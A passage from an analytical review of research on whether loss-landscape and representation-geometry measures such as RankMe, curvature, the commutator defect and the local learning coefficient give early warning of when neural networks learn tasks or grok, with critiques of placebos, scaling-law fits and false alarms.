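The February versions use the CCF of the differenced series, with 20 lags in each direction, and count a geometric measure as a precursor if its strongest correlation exceeds 0.3 and occurs at a lag where the geometry changes first. In the smallest network, the LLC led in none of the 24 combinations of task and level. Sharpness, computed on the loss of the whole mixture, led in 17 per cent of cases, the gradient covariance in about 50 per cent and the Fisher effective rank in about 62 per cent. RankMe led most often, in 71 per cent of cases, or five of the seven tasks that the network learned at the hardest level. This figure rises to 86 per cent if accuracy has to stay above the threshold for five checkpoints instead of three, and to 100 per cent for ten. Billa notes that the increase is mechanical, because a stricter rule puts the behavioural event later.

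The gradient covariance led no more often than the 49 per cent expected of an unrelated series whose peak fell at a random lag. That chance level assumes that nearly every unrelated pair passes the 0.3 threshold, as two smooth learning curves tend to. If only a third of unrelated pairs passed, chance would be about 16 per cent, which would put sharpness at chance and the gradient covariance well above it. Running surrogate series through the same search would show which figure applies.

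The local learning coefficient (LLC) led behaviour in none of the 24 cases. This result is more informative, because an unrelated series should have led in several. In 23 cases the cross-correlation peaked at exactly lag zero, and in the other, accuracy changed first. Billa interprets this as the LLC changing at the same time as behaviour. That may be right, but the uneven checkpoint spacing also pushes the peak towards lag zero.

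The five figures in the February ranking also do not all come from the same test. According to an appendix, the RankMe rates count cases where RankMe fell and then recovered before the behavioural event, at the hardest level only. The LLC rate comes from the CCF at all three levels. It is unclear which networks the 17 per cent figure describes. The main comparison gives it for the smallest network, but an appendix gives the same figure straight after describing Hessians computed for two Pythia models, and the paper's breakdown of computing time lists Hessian computations only for Pythia.

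The later version replaces the CCF with a comparison of dates, and computes the Hessian and the gradient covariance separately for each task. Both measures now change before the behavioural event in all eight hard cases in the smallest network (three hard tasks at three levels, minus one the network never learned). Billa describes these two series as noisy and still names RankMe as the only reliable precursor. The LLC changed at the same time as behaviour in the February version, but is now excluded from the comparison because it shows no discrete event that could be dated.

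Billa had given a reason in February to expect task-specific curvature to do better. In the Hessian of the whole mixture, the task currently contributing the most curvature hides early changes in the others. The later result matches what this account predicts, but Billa changed both the test and the data, and either change could have produced the reversal. Even the dates of the behavioural events moved slightly, with the earliest hard-task event in the smallest network at step 1,400 in the February data and step 1,600 in the later version. Dating events in the global Hessian and applying the CCF to the task-specific Hessians would separate the explanations.

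### What a date fixed in advance would score

An event can score eight out of eight without containing any information about the tasks or how training went. The end of warm-up, used here as a placebo, does so in the smallest network. It comes at step 1,000 in every run because Billa set that number in the training configuration, and the earliest of the eight hard-task events is at step 1,600. This placebo is a better guide to how to judge the score than the odds of getting it by chance, which would be 1 in 256 if the order in each case were a coin toss.

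The table below repeats this analysis for RankMe, using the February dates at the hardest level. It shows how often each change came before the behavioural event.

| Network | Behavioural events | RankMe came first | End of warm-up came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405,000 weights | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 1.8 million | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 7.4 million | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 25.2 million | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 85 million | 8 | 3 | 4 |
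| All | 39 | 20 | 19 |

The paper's headline result is that on the three hard tasks, RankMe's recovery came before the network learned the task in all 14 cases, across every network size. The end of warm-up, which serves as a placebo, also came first in all 14. On the easier tasks, RankMe does better in the two smallest networks because they learned some of those tasks before warm-up ended at step 1,000. The placebo does slightly better in the three larger networks because it comes before they learn sorting, and RankMe's recovery does not.

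RankMe and task-specific curvature may still be informative, but the score cannot distinguish an informative measure from a fixed step in training. An informative measure would change earlier for some tasks than for others, and the February data offer little evidence of this. Billa reports that RankMe collapses between step 0 and step 200 for all eight tasks at all five model sizes, whereas the behavioural events range from step 100 to step 56,000.

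Billa argues that a precursor becomes visible when a task is difficult relative to the network's capacity. Networks learn easy tasks during the collapse, so geometry and behaviour change together and their effects can't be separated. At the larger sizes, fewer than three checkpoints with task-specific measurements come before some of the easy events. Hard tasks take thousands more steps to learn, which leaves a gap between the geometric change and the behavioural one. This description fits the data well, but any early change with a fixed date would produce the same pattern, because the gap would still grow as harder tasks were learned later. The result also depends on which tasks are labelled hard. Counting sorting as a fourth hard task lowers RankMe's rate on hard tasks from 100 to 75 per cent in each of the three larger networks, because they learned to sort before RankMe had recovered.

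There are also fewer independent observations than cases. Billa estimates about 40 effectively independent observations in the February data, from eight tasks times five network sizes, because the difficulty levels of a task are closely related. Even that seems high, since all the tasks in one network also share the early collapse. For the question of order, the effective number is closer to five, one per network.

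### What causes the early collapse

Given the placebo, RankMe may be an indirect measurement of the learning-rate schedule, because it collapses during warm-up and the rising learning rate may cause the collapse. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports the same early collapse in Pythia and in OLMo-2, another family of openly released language models, and also reports that it coincides with the increase in the learning rate. After the collapse, the effective rank grows two- to threefold, and later the activations concentrate again along their main directions.

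Effective rank can also be low without warm-up. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer at a constant learning rate to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence modulo 17. Early in training, the network's internal vectors at different output positions became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, and the network kept repeating the same output token. Cosine similarity is a different measure from RankMe, but nearly parallel vectors also have a low effective rank.

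Their experiments also give some evidence about why the collapse ends. The loss hardly moved between steps 50 and 150, but during that time the network's attention (the weights that determine which earlier tokens it draws on) shifted towards the correct inputs, and the collapse began to ease. The recovery therefore came before the sudden drop in loss. When the researchers multiplied the attention on the correct inputs by ten from the start, the similarity peaked at about 0.6 and the network learned sooner. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged both the collapse and the plateau in the loss. Starting the network with its final attention weights nearly removed both, but starting it with the final weights of other components did not.

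This is better evidence of a link than anything in Billa's networks, because when the duration of the collapse changed, so did the time of learning. It also suggests that slow learning of attention keeps the internal vectors parallel and the loss high, and that both problems ease as attention improves. If so, RankMe's recovery would be an early stage of learning the task, which could still be useful as a warning. The initial fall would be much less useful, since it happens whether or not the network is about to learn anything.

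Varying the length of warm-up would test this directly in Billa's networks. If the collapse moved with the warm-up schedule but the hard-task events still happened at the same points in training, the collapse could be ruled out as a signal of when the networks learn those tasks.

### Predicting which task comes next

Billa tests prediction as well as the order of events, and these tests are the most useful part of the paper. The collapse happens at a similar point in training for every task, but its depth differs. On remainders, RankMe's minimum averages 2.12 across the five network sizes, with a standard deviation of only 0.17, although the largest network has 210 times as many weights as the smallest. Billa suggests that this reflects the task, since remainders can be arranged around a circle, which needs two dimensions. The minimum is 3.93 for addition and 5.25 for multiplication, where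 it varies much more between sizes.

If the floor measures a task's complexity, it might predict how long the network will take to learn the task. For pairs of tasks within each network, Billa checked whether the order of their floors matched the order of their behavioural events.

| Pairs compared | Correct | Rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One easy, one hard | 65 of 70 | 93% | 86–99% |
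| Both hard | 9 of 13 | 69% | 46–92% |
| Both easy | 23 of 44 | 52% | 39–66% |
| Pairs whose order reverses between sizes | 9 of 35 | 26% | 11–40% |

The result in the first row is less impressive given how the easy and hard classes were formed, since anyone who reads the task descriptions would also guess that three-digit addition takes longer to learn than copying. Within the easy class, the floor does no better than guessing. Within the hard class, it scores 69 per cent, but the interval includes 50 per cent, and Billa attributes much of the score to multiplication being plainly the hardest of the three tasks.

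The last row, which Billa calls the swap test, is the closest to practical use. Some networks learn addition before remainders, and others learn remainders first. A monitor that only reflects the general difficulty of the tasks cannot detect such a reversal, but one that tracks a particular network's progress should. RankMe got the direction right in 26 per cent of cases, which Billa notes is significantly below chance. Although its floor misses the reversals, this probably does not mean that RankMe is informative in reverse. The floors are fairly stable properties of the tasks, so their order seldom changes between sizes, and if the test counts an unchanged order as a failure, 50 per cent is the wrong benchmark.

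The size of RankMe's recovery correlates with the date of learning at 0.74, but Billa rightly rejects it as a predictor because a network that takes longer to learn a task also has longer to recover beforehand. The speed of recovery avoids this problem but does not predict the order in which a network learns tasks. Billa tried 13 geometric indicators in all, including the date at which the LLC changes most and the share of the largest gradient direction. None of them preceded the change in behaviour in more than 69 per cent of tasks at every size.

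The paper's other evidence for hidden progress comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that Billa trained to read the correct answer from a network's activations. Before the behavioural event, the probes were more accurate than the network's own answers for all eight tasks at all five sizes. But a probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. For comparing numbers, probes reached about 96 per cent accuracy at step 0, when the weights were still random. The relevant measure is therefore the improvement in probe accuracy during training. For the hard tasks, it averages 14 percentage points in the smallest network and 7 in the 85-million-parameter one, and for remainders it rounds to zero at two of the five sizes. So the probes show real hidden learning in addition and multiplication, but very little in remainders, although RankMe "leads" on remainders at every size.

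### Freezing layers during the collapse

RankMe falls furthest in the layers nearest the output. Billa takes this to mean that a network first settles the form of its output and then adjusts its earlier layers to support it. To test whether the collapse contributes to learning, Billa froze the weights of selected layers for the first 1,000 steps and recorded when the network learned each task.

When Billa froze the output layer of the smallest, two-layer network, it learned three-digit addition at step 33,500 instead of step 19,500. Freezing the input layer brought this forward to step 11,500. This asymmetry would be expected if early changes in the output layer mattered most, but the other hard tasks do not show it. The network learned remainders 500 steps later with the output layer frozen and 2,500 steps later with the input layer frozen. It never learned multiplication in the ordinary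 run, but did so at step 84,000 with the output layer frozen.

The result did not replicate in the six-layer network of 7.4 million weights. When either the first or the last layer was frozen, the network learned all three hard tasks slightly earlier. When the last two layers were frozen together, it learned multiplication 6,000 steps later and the other two tasks earlier. Billa calls the evidence suggestive in the smallest network and inconclusive in the larger one, and adds that freezing the output layer of a two-layer network also freezes half the model.

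I would be inclined to discount even the suggestive part, were it not for the size of the addition effect; 

without repeated runs, though, nobody can say how unusual a shift of 14,000 steps is. Dates in these networks can move a good deal for no obvious reason. The 7.4-million network learned eight-digit parity at step 200 in the ordinary run and at step 2,500 with its first layer frozen, and six-digit parity jumps between step 100 and step 3,900 from one network size to another. Repeating each condition with several seeds would show whether the delay in addition stands out.

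### From the small networks to Pythia

Billa also measured the geometry of Pythia models, and the results again differ between versions of the paper. The February versions follow the models with 160 and 410 million weights through all 154 checkpoints, using seven sets of test examples for abilities such as arithmetic, grammar and factual recall. The early collapse reappears, with RankMe falling by 50 to 90 per cent and reaching its low between steps 32 and 256 on every set. But RankMe does not consistently lead the corresponding ability. It lags behaviour in the smaller model, and the results are mixed in the larger one.

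For the model with 2.8 billion weights, Billa examined 17 checkpoints between steps 50,000 and 80,000. The model's arithmetic improves markedly at about step 65,000, but RankMe on the arithmetic examples shows no distinctive change around that point and drifts down as it does on most of the other sets. Billa concluded in February that the precursor requires training on clearly separated tasks, which ordinary text does not provide.

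The later version reports that, on a logical deduction task that is hard for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the geometric change comes about 49,000 steps before the behavioural one, while easy benchmarks show no gap. Billa now attributes the difference to task difficulty relative to model capacity, as in the small networks. This is one task in one training run, so it can illustrate the explanation but hardly test it. Also, if RankMe reaches its low in the first few hundred steps, as it does in the two smaller Pythia models, the 49,000-step gap mostly reflects how late the model learned logical deduction. By the same measure, the geometric change would precede the arithmetic improvement at step 65,000 by even longer, although Billa found no sign of that improvement in the geometry at the time.

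RankMe may also measure the wrong part of a language model's activations. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions in the activations of the Pythia model with 1 billion weights, its accuracy on a science quiz fell from 84 to 23 per cent. When they removed only those ten directions, accuracy was 85 per cent. RankMe depends most on the strongest directions, so it can change a lot while the information needed for the answers stays the same.

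Billa measured loss barriers only in the Pythia part of the study, between neighbouring checkpoints. They were highest in the first 10,000 steps and declined as training settled. Billa suggests that the models cross a rough part of the loss landscape during the collapse and then enter smoother basins. This explanation fits the timing only loosely, because the collapse ends by about step 256 while the barriers stay high until step 10,000.

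A simpler explanation is that the weights move further between checkpoints early on. If the loss curves downwards with curvature $-h$ along a line of length $d$, the barrier is $hd^2/8$, so doubling the distance at fixed curvature quadruples the barrier. Dividing each barrier by the squared distance between its two checkpoints would show how much of the decline remains. For the method, Billa cites *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* (Vlaar and Frankle, 2021). But Vlaar and Frankle mostly studied image networks, and they drew the line from the initial weights to the final ones. That path is far longer and may cross a barrier even if no two neighbouring checkpoints have one between them.

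Evidence from weight averaging suggests that the barriers in the larger Pythia models are low. *Early Weight Averaging meets High Learning Rates for LLM Pre-training* (2023) averaged the weights of Pythia checkpoints 3,000 steps apart, three times Billa's usual spacing. The averaged models with 1 and 2.8 billion weights did better on test data than the saved checkpoints. For the models with 6.9 and 12 billion weights, the gains were largest early and midway through training. A high barrier between the checkpoints would probably have made the averages worse. These results are compatible with an early peak in Billa's barriers, but the peak may be small. Billa does not test whether the barriers come before any particular ability, and a series that declines once over the whole run could hardly distinguish one ability from another.

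Billa acknowledges most of these limits. The tasks are much simpler than natural language, the networks are small, and the evidence is mainly about the order in which changes occur. The Pythia test sets contain only 16 to 200 examples each, against 1,000 for the small networks, so the Pythia RankMe curves are noisier. In the February versions, Billa also makes a testable prediction that models trained to follow instructions, where the prompt clearly marks out each task, should show the task-specific lead that ordinary language models lack.

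## Curvature before grokking

Billa's networks trained on a constant supply of new examples, so they had little chance to memorise. Networks that grok first memorise a small, fixed training set, then generalise thousands of steps later. A geometric measure that changed between these two points would be valuable, since the training loss is already near zero by then. But its predictive value would be easy to overrate, because grokking follows memorisation by definition, so anything that changes when a network finishes memorising will change before the network groks.

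Xu makes the most developed claim for such a measure in two 2026 papers. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* studied small transformers learning arithmetic, and *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* extended the work to two other tasks.

### The commutator defect

Both papers track the commutator defect, which measures how much the result of two gradient steps depends on their order. One draws two random batches of training examples, A and B, at a checkpoint with weights $w$. One takes a gradient step on A and then a step on B, and records the final weights $w_{AB}$. One then returns to $w$, takes the steps in the opposite order, and records $w_{BA}$. The defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the lengths of the two steps as taken from $w$:

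$$D=\frac{\lVert w_{AB}-w_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert \eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert \eta g_B\rVert}.$$

Here $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients at $w$, and $\eta$ is the step size, which Xu fixes at 0.001 for the measurement.

The order matters because the first step moves the weights to a place where the second batch has a slightly different gradient. Moving by $-\eta g_A$ changes the gradient on B by about $-\eta H_B g_A$, where $H_B$ is the Hessian of the loss on batch B. The two end points are therefore approximately

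$$w_{AB}\approx w-\eta g_A-\eta g_B+\eta^2 H_B g_A,\qquad w_{BA}\approx w-\eta g_A-\eta g_B+\eta^2 H_A g_B.$$

Subtracting leaves $\eta^2(H_B g_A-H_A g_B)$, the difference between two Hessian-gradient products. Each measurement takes four gradient computations and does not require computing a Hessian. Xu reports the median of nine measurements for arithmetic and of five for the other tasks.

The defect is zero where the loss has no curvature, but it can also be zero where the loss is curved. Suppose a network has one weight, the loss on A is $2w^2$, and the loss on B is $(w-1)^2$, giving constant curvatures of 4 and 2. Starting from $w=3$ with $\eta=0.1$, stepping on A first leads to 1.64 and stepping on B first leads to 1.56, a gap of 0.08. If both losses had the same curvatures but their minima were at zero, either order would lead to 1.44 and the defect would be zero. The defect therefore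 also depends on where the two batches' losses have their minima.

The defect also depends on the size of the gradients. Starting from $w=0.5$ in the same example, the gap is still 0.08, but the steps are 0.2 and 0.1 instead of 1.2 and 0.4. The defect therefore rises 24-fold, from 0.17 to 4, with no change in curvature. This matters for grokking because gradients shrink as a network memorises its training set. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the curvature tends to shrink as well, which offsets some of the effect. Even so, a rising defect is evidence of rising curvature only if the gradients have not shrunk much, so a plot of the defect should also show the length of the gradients.

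### Lead times on three kinds of task

For the arithmetic experiments, Xu trained two-layer transformers with about 290,000 weights on six operations modulo 97, using half of all number pairs. The networks grokked four of the operations, including addition and multiplication, but never grokked the other two, $a^2+ab+b^2$ and $a^3+ab$, which are more complicated.

The second paper covers two tasks, SCAN and Dyck-1. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In Dyck-1, it takes a string of brackets and outputs the nesting depth at each position. The training sets are small, with 2,048 commands for SCAN and 50 strings for Dyck-1.

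The onset rule is the same throughout. The defect must exceed both 20 and ten times its baseline, which is the median of the first three measurements. Xu dates grokking at 90 per cent test accuracy on arithmetic, and at 98 per cent for three evaluations in a row on the other two tasks.

At the standard learning rate, the defect's onset came before grokking in all 12 arithmetic runs that grokked (four operations with three seeds each). The lead ranged from 600 to 1,600 steps, with a mean of 1,117. The average grokking step for each operation was between about 1,900 and 3,400. Xu then varied the learning rate about 300-fold. The lead was 95 per cent of the time to grokking at the lowest rate and 24 per cent at the second highest. Xu describes the relationship as a scaling law, with the lead proportional to the grokking time raised to a power above 1 on all three kinds of task.

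| Task | Runs | Grokked | In the fit | Exponent | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 108 | 72 | 43 | 1.27 | 0.97 |
| SCAN | 13 | 12 | 11 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| Dyck-1 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 1.13 | 0.91 |

The fit includes only runs with a detectable onset, so it leaves out 29 of the 72 arithmetic runs that grokked. Many of the omitted runs were probably fast. At the highest learning rates the defect peaked at only about 20 to 60, so a threshold of 20 is hard to reach. One SCAN network also grokked, at step 2,500, without a detected onset. The detection rule would therefore have given no warning of grokking in any of these runs, although Xu describes the onset as necessary for it.

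Some of the lead also comes from the strict definition of grokking, which requires accuracy to stay above 98 per cent for three evaluations. Elsewhere in the second paper, Xu dates grokking by the first step with 95 per cent accuracy, which reduces the mean lead from about 4,700 steps to 800 in three Dyck-1 runs and from about 5,800 to 2,000 in three SCAN runs. The most extreme case is a Dyck-1 run at the highest learning rate, where accuracy repeatedly rose above 98 per cent and fell below it again. Accuracy first passed 98 per cent at step 900, the same step as the defect's onset, but did not stay above it for three evaluations until step 11,900. The entire stated lead of 11,000 steps is therefore the time accuracy took to settle.

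### Testing the scaling law

The lead is the grokking time minus the onset time, so it is part of the grokking time it is compared with. If the onset comes early in a long run, the lead nearly equals the grokking time, so the two have to correlate strongly.

An exponent above 1 doesn't require an informative signal either. If the onset came at the same step $c$ in every run, it couldn't predict differences in the grokking time $t$. The lead would still be $t-c$, and its slope against $t$ on logarithmic axes would be $t/(t-c)$, which is always greater than 1. Xu lists the onset and grokking steps for each of the 11 SCAN runs, and replacing every measured onset with step 1,000 gives an exponent of 1.21 and an $R^2$ of 0.985, almost the same as the published 1.18 and 0.990.

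The law also fails within the range of the data. Refitting the SCAN runs reproduces Xu's formula, in which the lead is $0.149\,t^{1.18}$ for a network that takes $t$ steps to grok. When $t$ exceeds about 39,000, the formula puts the onset before training began. One SCAN network took 115,000 steps to grok, which gives a lead of about 140,000 steps and an onset 25,000 steps before training. The actual onset was at step 3,000. The Dyck-1 formula also gives an onset before training when $t$ exceeds about 51,000, and one of those runs took 68,000 steps.

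On Dyck-1, the exponent depends on a single run. The text reports a fit to 14 runs, but the table lists 15 with a positive lead, and only a fit to all 15 gives the published exponent of 1.13. One of them, marked "late onset", has a lead of just 200 steps. Without that run, the exponent falls to 0.97, so the claim that the lead grows faster than the grokking time no longer holds for this task.

A forecaster needs to know whether a later onset means later grokking, which is a different question from whether the law holds, because only the onset time is known when the warning appears. Across learning rates, a later onset usually does mean later grokking, but a lower learning rate slows down everything in training, and the experimenter chose the learning rate. The harder test compares runs of the same task at the same learning rate. The table lists the seeds in the same order in both columns.

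| Task | Learning rate | Defect onset (step) | Grokking (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 0.00005 | 1,000; 2,000; 2,000 | 14,500; 27,000; 14,000 |
| SCAN | 0.0001 | 700; 1,700; 1,000 | 6,500; 7,000; 7,200 |
| SCAN | 0.0005 | 1,000; 1,500; 1,500 | 1,800; 16,000; 4,000 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.0001 | 13,500; 1,000; 9,000 | 29,000; 44,000; 32,000 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.0005 | 600; 400; 1,000 | 5,800; 6,800; 10,800 |
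| Dyck-1 | 0.001 | 200; 200; 200 | 2,900; 4,400; 7,500 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.003 | 500; 1,000 | 2,100; 1,200 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.01 | 900; 300; 200 | 11,900; 2,900; 3,700 |

The table contains 17 pairs of runs with the same task and learning rate but different onsets. The run with the earlier onset grokked first in nine of them, about what chance would give. In the slowest Dyck-1 group, the order of grokking is the exact reverse of the order of onset. The small number of pairs and the gaps of 100 to 500 steps between measurements could hide a moderate link, but these pairs don't suggest that onset time helps forecast when a particular run will grok.

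### Runs that never generalise

The defect also grows in networks that never grok. On the two arithmetic operations that the networks failed to learn, it reached 30 to 50 times its baseline, well above the tenfold increase in the rule. It reached at least 513 times the baseline in runs that grokked, and at most 47 times in the others. But Xu reports that the two groups overlap early in training, before any network has grokked, and concludes that the onset does not distinguish the runs that will generalise from those that won't.

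Removing weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero, gives a closer comparison because the task stays the same. Networks trained this way on the four learnable operations showed comparable growth in the defect but did not generalise during the same period. Xu also found no combination of the defect with two related geometric measures that could tell the groups apart in advance. Xu suggests that local curvature may not be enough to predict grokking, because the outcome also depends on regularisation and on whether a generalising solution with small weights exists.

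The second paper is more optimistic, calling the defect a robust early-warning signal and reporting no false positives among six control runs without weight decay. Its stated evidence is that none of the six networks grokked, which shows that the controls worked as intended. But a false positive would be a run in which the defect crossed its threshold and no grokking followed, so any control that crossed the threshold should count as one. The first paper gives reason to expect that some would.

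### Suppressing and amplifying the defect

Xu also intervened in training, which can provide evidence about causes that the timing of events cannot. In the arithmetic experiments, Xu found the 16 or so directions along which the attention weights had moved most in a completed run. In new runs, Xu then weakened the part of the gradient outside those directions from step 500 onwards. Weakening it by 75 per cent delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, and removing it prevented grokking in all 12 runs.

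Complete removal is not very informative, because it leaves the optimiser only 16 of 290,000 directions, and keeping 16 random directions also prevented grokking. Partial removal seems more informative, since weakening the gradient outside random directions made a difference of less than 50 steps, but the choice of optimiser alone may explain why that difference was so small. Sixteen random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so this control shrinks nearly the whole gradient by the same factor. AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, rescales gradients by their recent size and largely cancels such a change.

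To amplify the defect, Xu pushed the weights every 50 steps along the difference between the weights produced by the two orders of gradient steps. The pushes were 50 to 500 times as large as an ordinary gradient step. All 27 networks still grokked at about the usual time, around step 3,200.

The results on the other two tasks were different:

| Intervention | Arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
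| None | about 3,200 | 9,500 to 17,500 | about 2,900 |
| Pushes along the defect | No change | Did not grok | about 1,500 |
| Noise at right angles to the gradient | No change | about 8,500 | about 40% sooner |
| Gradient restricted to learned directions | Delayed or prevented | about 28,500 | about 4,500 |

Xu reports that noise made grokking on SCAN 32 per cent faster than the fastest ordinary run. But that run took 9,500 steps, so the improvement is closer to 10 per cent. The three ordinary SCAN runs at the same learning rate in the main experiment also grokked sooner than the run with noise, between steps 6,500 and 7,200. On Dyck-1, noise had a larger effect, halving the time to grokking. The delay there is less striking, because ordinary Dyck-1 networks with different seeds grokked anywhere between steps 2,900 and 7,500.

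Restricting the gradient delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks, and Xu takes this as evidence that grokking requires curvature outside the learned directions. But the intervention removes movement in those directions, and a network may need that movement to reach a generalising solution whether or not the defect rose beforehand. The interventions also cannot show that the defect predicts anything in an unmodified run, because a condition can be necessary for grokking without indicating when grokking will occur.

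### Forecasts from early oscillations

Attempts to forecast grokking from the loss landscape predate the commutator defect. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) wanted to avoid training runs for thousands of steps if they would never generalise. They trained two-layer transformers on modular addition with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. After filtering out the slow trend, they measured how strongly each run's training loss oscillated over the first 400 steps. A map of oscillation strength across these combinations resembled a map of validation accuracy after 10,000 steps, which suggested that early oscillations could identify the runs that would grok.

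They linked the oscillations to curvature through the equations of continuous gradient descent, in which the loss falls at the rate $\lVert g\rVert^2$ and its second derivative in time is $2g^\top H g$. But under those equations the loss can only fall, so oscillations have to come from finite step sizes or the optimiser's momentum. The oscillations therefore reflect the training settings as well as the landscape.

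This also weakens the evidence from the two maps. Their axes are learning rate and weight decay, which affect both the oscillations and the final accuracy. The maps could therefore look similar even if, at fixed settings, oscillations did not help predict the outcome of a particular run. The team notes that large learning rates increase oscillations without necessarily leading to grokking. The method also forecasts only whether grokking will happen, and it counts any network that generalises within the budget as having grokked, even without a long delay.

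In 2022, Thilak and colleagues described the "slingshot" effect, sudden spikes in the training loss that seemed to accompany grokking almost every time. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) notes that Nanda and colleagues had found grokking without slingshots, and suggests that slingshots may help when they do occur by preventing rounding errors from setting some examples' gradients to zero. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) traces the spikes to low numerical precision. If that is right, a forecast of grokking based on the spikes could change when the same network trains with more precise arithmetic. *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* (2026) proposes that some instability helps the optimiser reach a generalising solution, while too much makes training diverge. If so, a count of oscillations would be hard to interpret, because more of them would not always favour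 generalisation.

Newer studies test such signals as alarms and count the false ones. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) collected 466 grokking runs and included the oscillation measure as a baseline. On arithmetic, no forecaster Howe tried could keep false alarms to 5 per cent, because some networks that never generalised showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before grokking. On networks that classify handwritten digits, a forecaster combining several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, but it stopped working when Howe changed the training recipe. A label-free spectral measure at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a prespecified confirmation test it raised false alarms and turned out to be detecting mostly the experimental intervention.

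A method that does not measure curvature can give about as much warning of grokking as Xu's. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, tracked the probabilities that a network gave to the correct answers on 100 training examples. Their alarm goes off when these probabilities stop following a simple linear pattern over time. On modular addition, it went off before grokking in four of the five runs that grokked, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, but it also went off in six of the 12 that did not. A more sensitive threshold caught all five and lengthened the median lead to 1,774 steps, but raised false alarms in 11 of the 12. With another set of seeds, the original threshold produced almost no alarms. These results are modest, but the commutator defect would need to be scored in the same way before anyone could say that measuring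 curvature improves prediction.

### Does the landscape become flat first?

Other researchers have asked whether networks grok because they reach a flatter part of the landscape. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) measured relative flatness, which combines the curvature at the network's last layer with the size of that layer's weights to reduce the rescaling problem. In transformers learning modular arithmetic, the landscape was sharp by this measure throughout memorisation and flattened abruptly as test accuracy began to rise, "never before". Relative flatness can therefore mark the transition in this setting, but it gives no advance warning.

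The team also penalised flat solutions during training, which delayed generalisation even in image and language models that do not normally grok. They concluded that relative flatness may be necessary for generalisation.

*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) tested the opposite intervention and found that low sharpness did not predict later generalisation. It used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher and so steers training towards flatter regions. Across 180 runs on modular addition, SAM without weight decay produced the flattest networks in the study, but none of them grokked. Of 200 runs with weight decay, 99 per cent grokked, although their final sharpness was higher. For a one-layer network trained on addition modulo 113, mean sharpness was 0.055 with weight decay and 0.002 with no regularisation.

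Harwani presents this as a challenge to the claim that flatness is necessary. It is strong evidence that flatness is not sufficient, but whether it is also evidence against necessity depends on how flatness is measured. By Han and colleagues' measure, the networks that grokked in that setting were flatter on average than the unregularised ones (about 9 versus 48), though both values varied widely between seeds. SAM alone, at its weakest setting, also gave a value of about 9, but without any grokking. Harwani adds that relative flatness can change when a classifier becomes more confident, even if its answers stay the same.

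Combining SAM with weight decay made networks grok up to four times sooner, measured in passes through the training data. Each SAM step needs an additional gradient computation, so the saving in computing time is smaller. Harwani explains the result with a two-layer network that can solve a task by memorising each example or by using a shared rule. The two solutions can have the same total curvature, but with enough examples the memorising one needs larger weights. Weight decay therefore favours the shared rule, while SAM can make the memorising solution unstable once the weights are small enough. In this account, curvature affects how quickly a network stops memorising, and weight decay determines which solution it reaches next. That would also fit Xu's networks without weight decay, whose defect grew without the usual grokking.

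In one theoretical case, curvature changes first and drives what follows. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, analyse two-layer networks that at first cannot learn the harder features of a task and slightly overfit their training data. Given enough data, the Hessian then develops negative eigenvalues, which correspond to directions in which the loss curves downwards, and these directions lead the network to the harder features. The commutator defect cannot detect this change specifically, because it is a length and does not indicate the sign of the curvature. Tracking the smallest eigenvalue would be a more direct test. Notsawo and colleagues tracked it in their transformers and found that it stayed close to zero for most of training and turned negative only during slingshots.

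## The local learning coefficient and stages of development

The local learning coefficient (LLC) comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. The theory gives a reason to expect the LLC to change when a network starts to compute something different, but less clearly a reason to expect it to change beforehand.

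### Fit against complexity

The theory describes Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner never settles on one set of weights. It spreads probability over all of them, with more on weights that fit the data better. The total probability of a region around a minimum $w^*$ depends on how well the weights there fit and on how much room they have. Watanabe's formula, which Hoogland and colleagues take as their starting point, puts this in terms of free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the region's share of probability, up to a constant:

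$$F_n \approx n\,L_n(w^*) + \lambda \ln n.$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $L_n$ is the average loss on them and $\lambda$ is the LLC. The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the probability. The first term grows in proportion to $n$ and the second in proportion to $\log n$, so a better fit matters more relative to a lower LLC as $n$ grows.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and a more complex one has a loss of 0.48 and an LLC of 30. With 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 569 and 687, and the simple solution has nearly all the probability. With 20,000 examples, they are about 10,099 and 9,897, and the complex solution has nearly all of it. The two are equally probable at about 9,100 examples. Between 8,840 and 9,400 examples, the odds go from roughly 150 to 1 in favour of the simple solution to 150 to 1 against it.

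If two solutions fit the training data equally well, the first terms cancel and the solution with the lower LLC is favoured. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* explains grokking this way, as a move from a memorising solution to a generalising one with a lower LLC, so the LLC can fall as well as rise at a transition.

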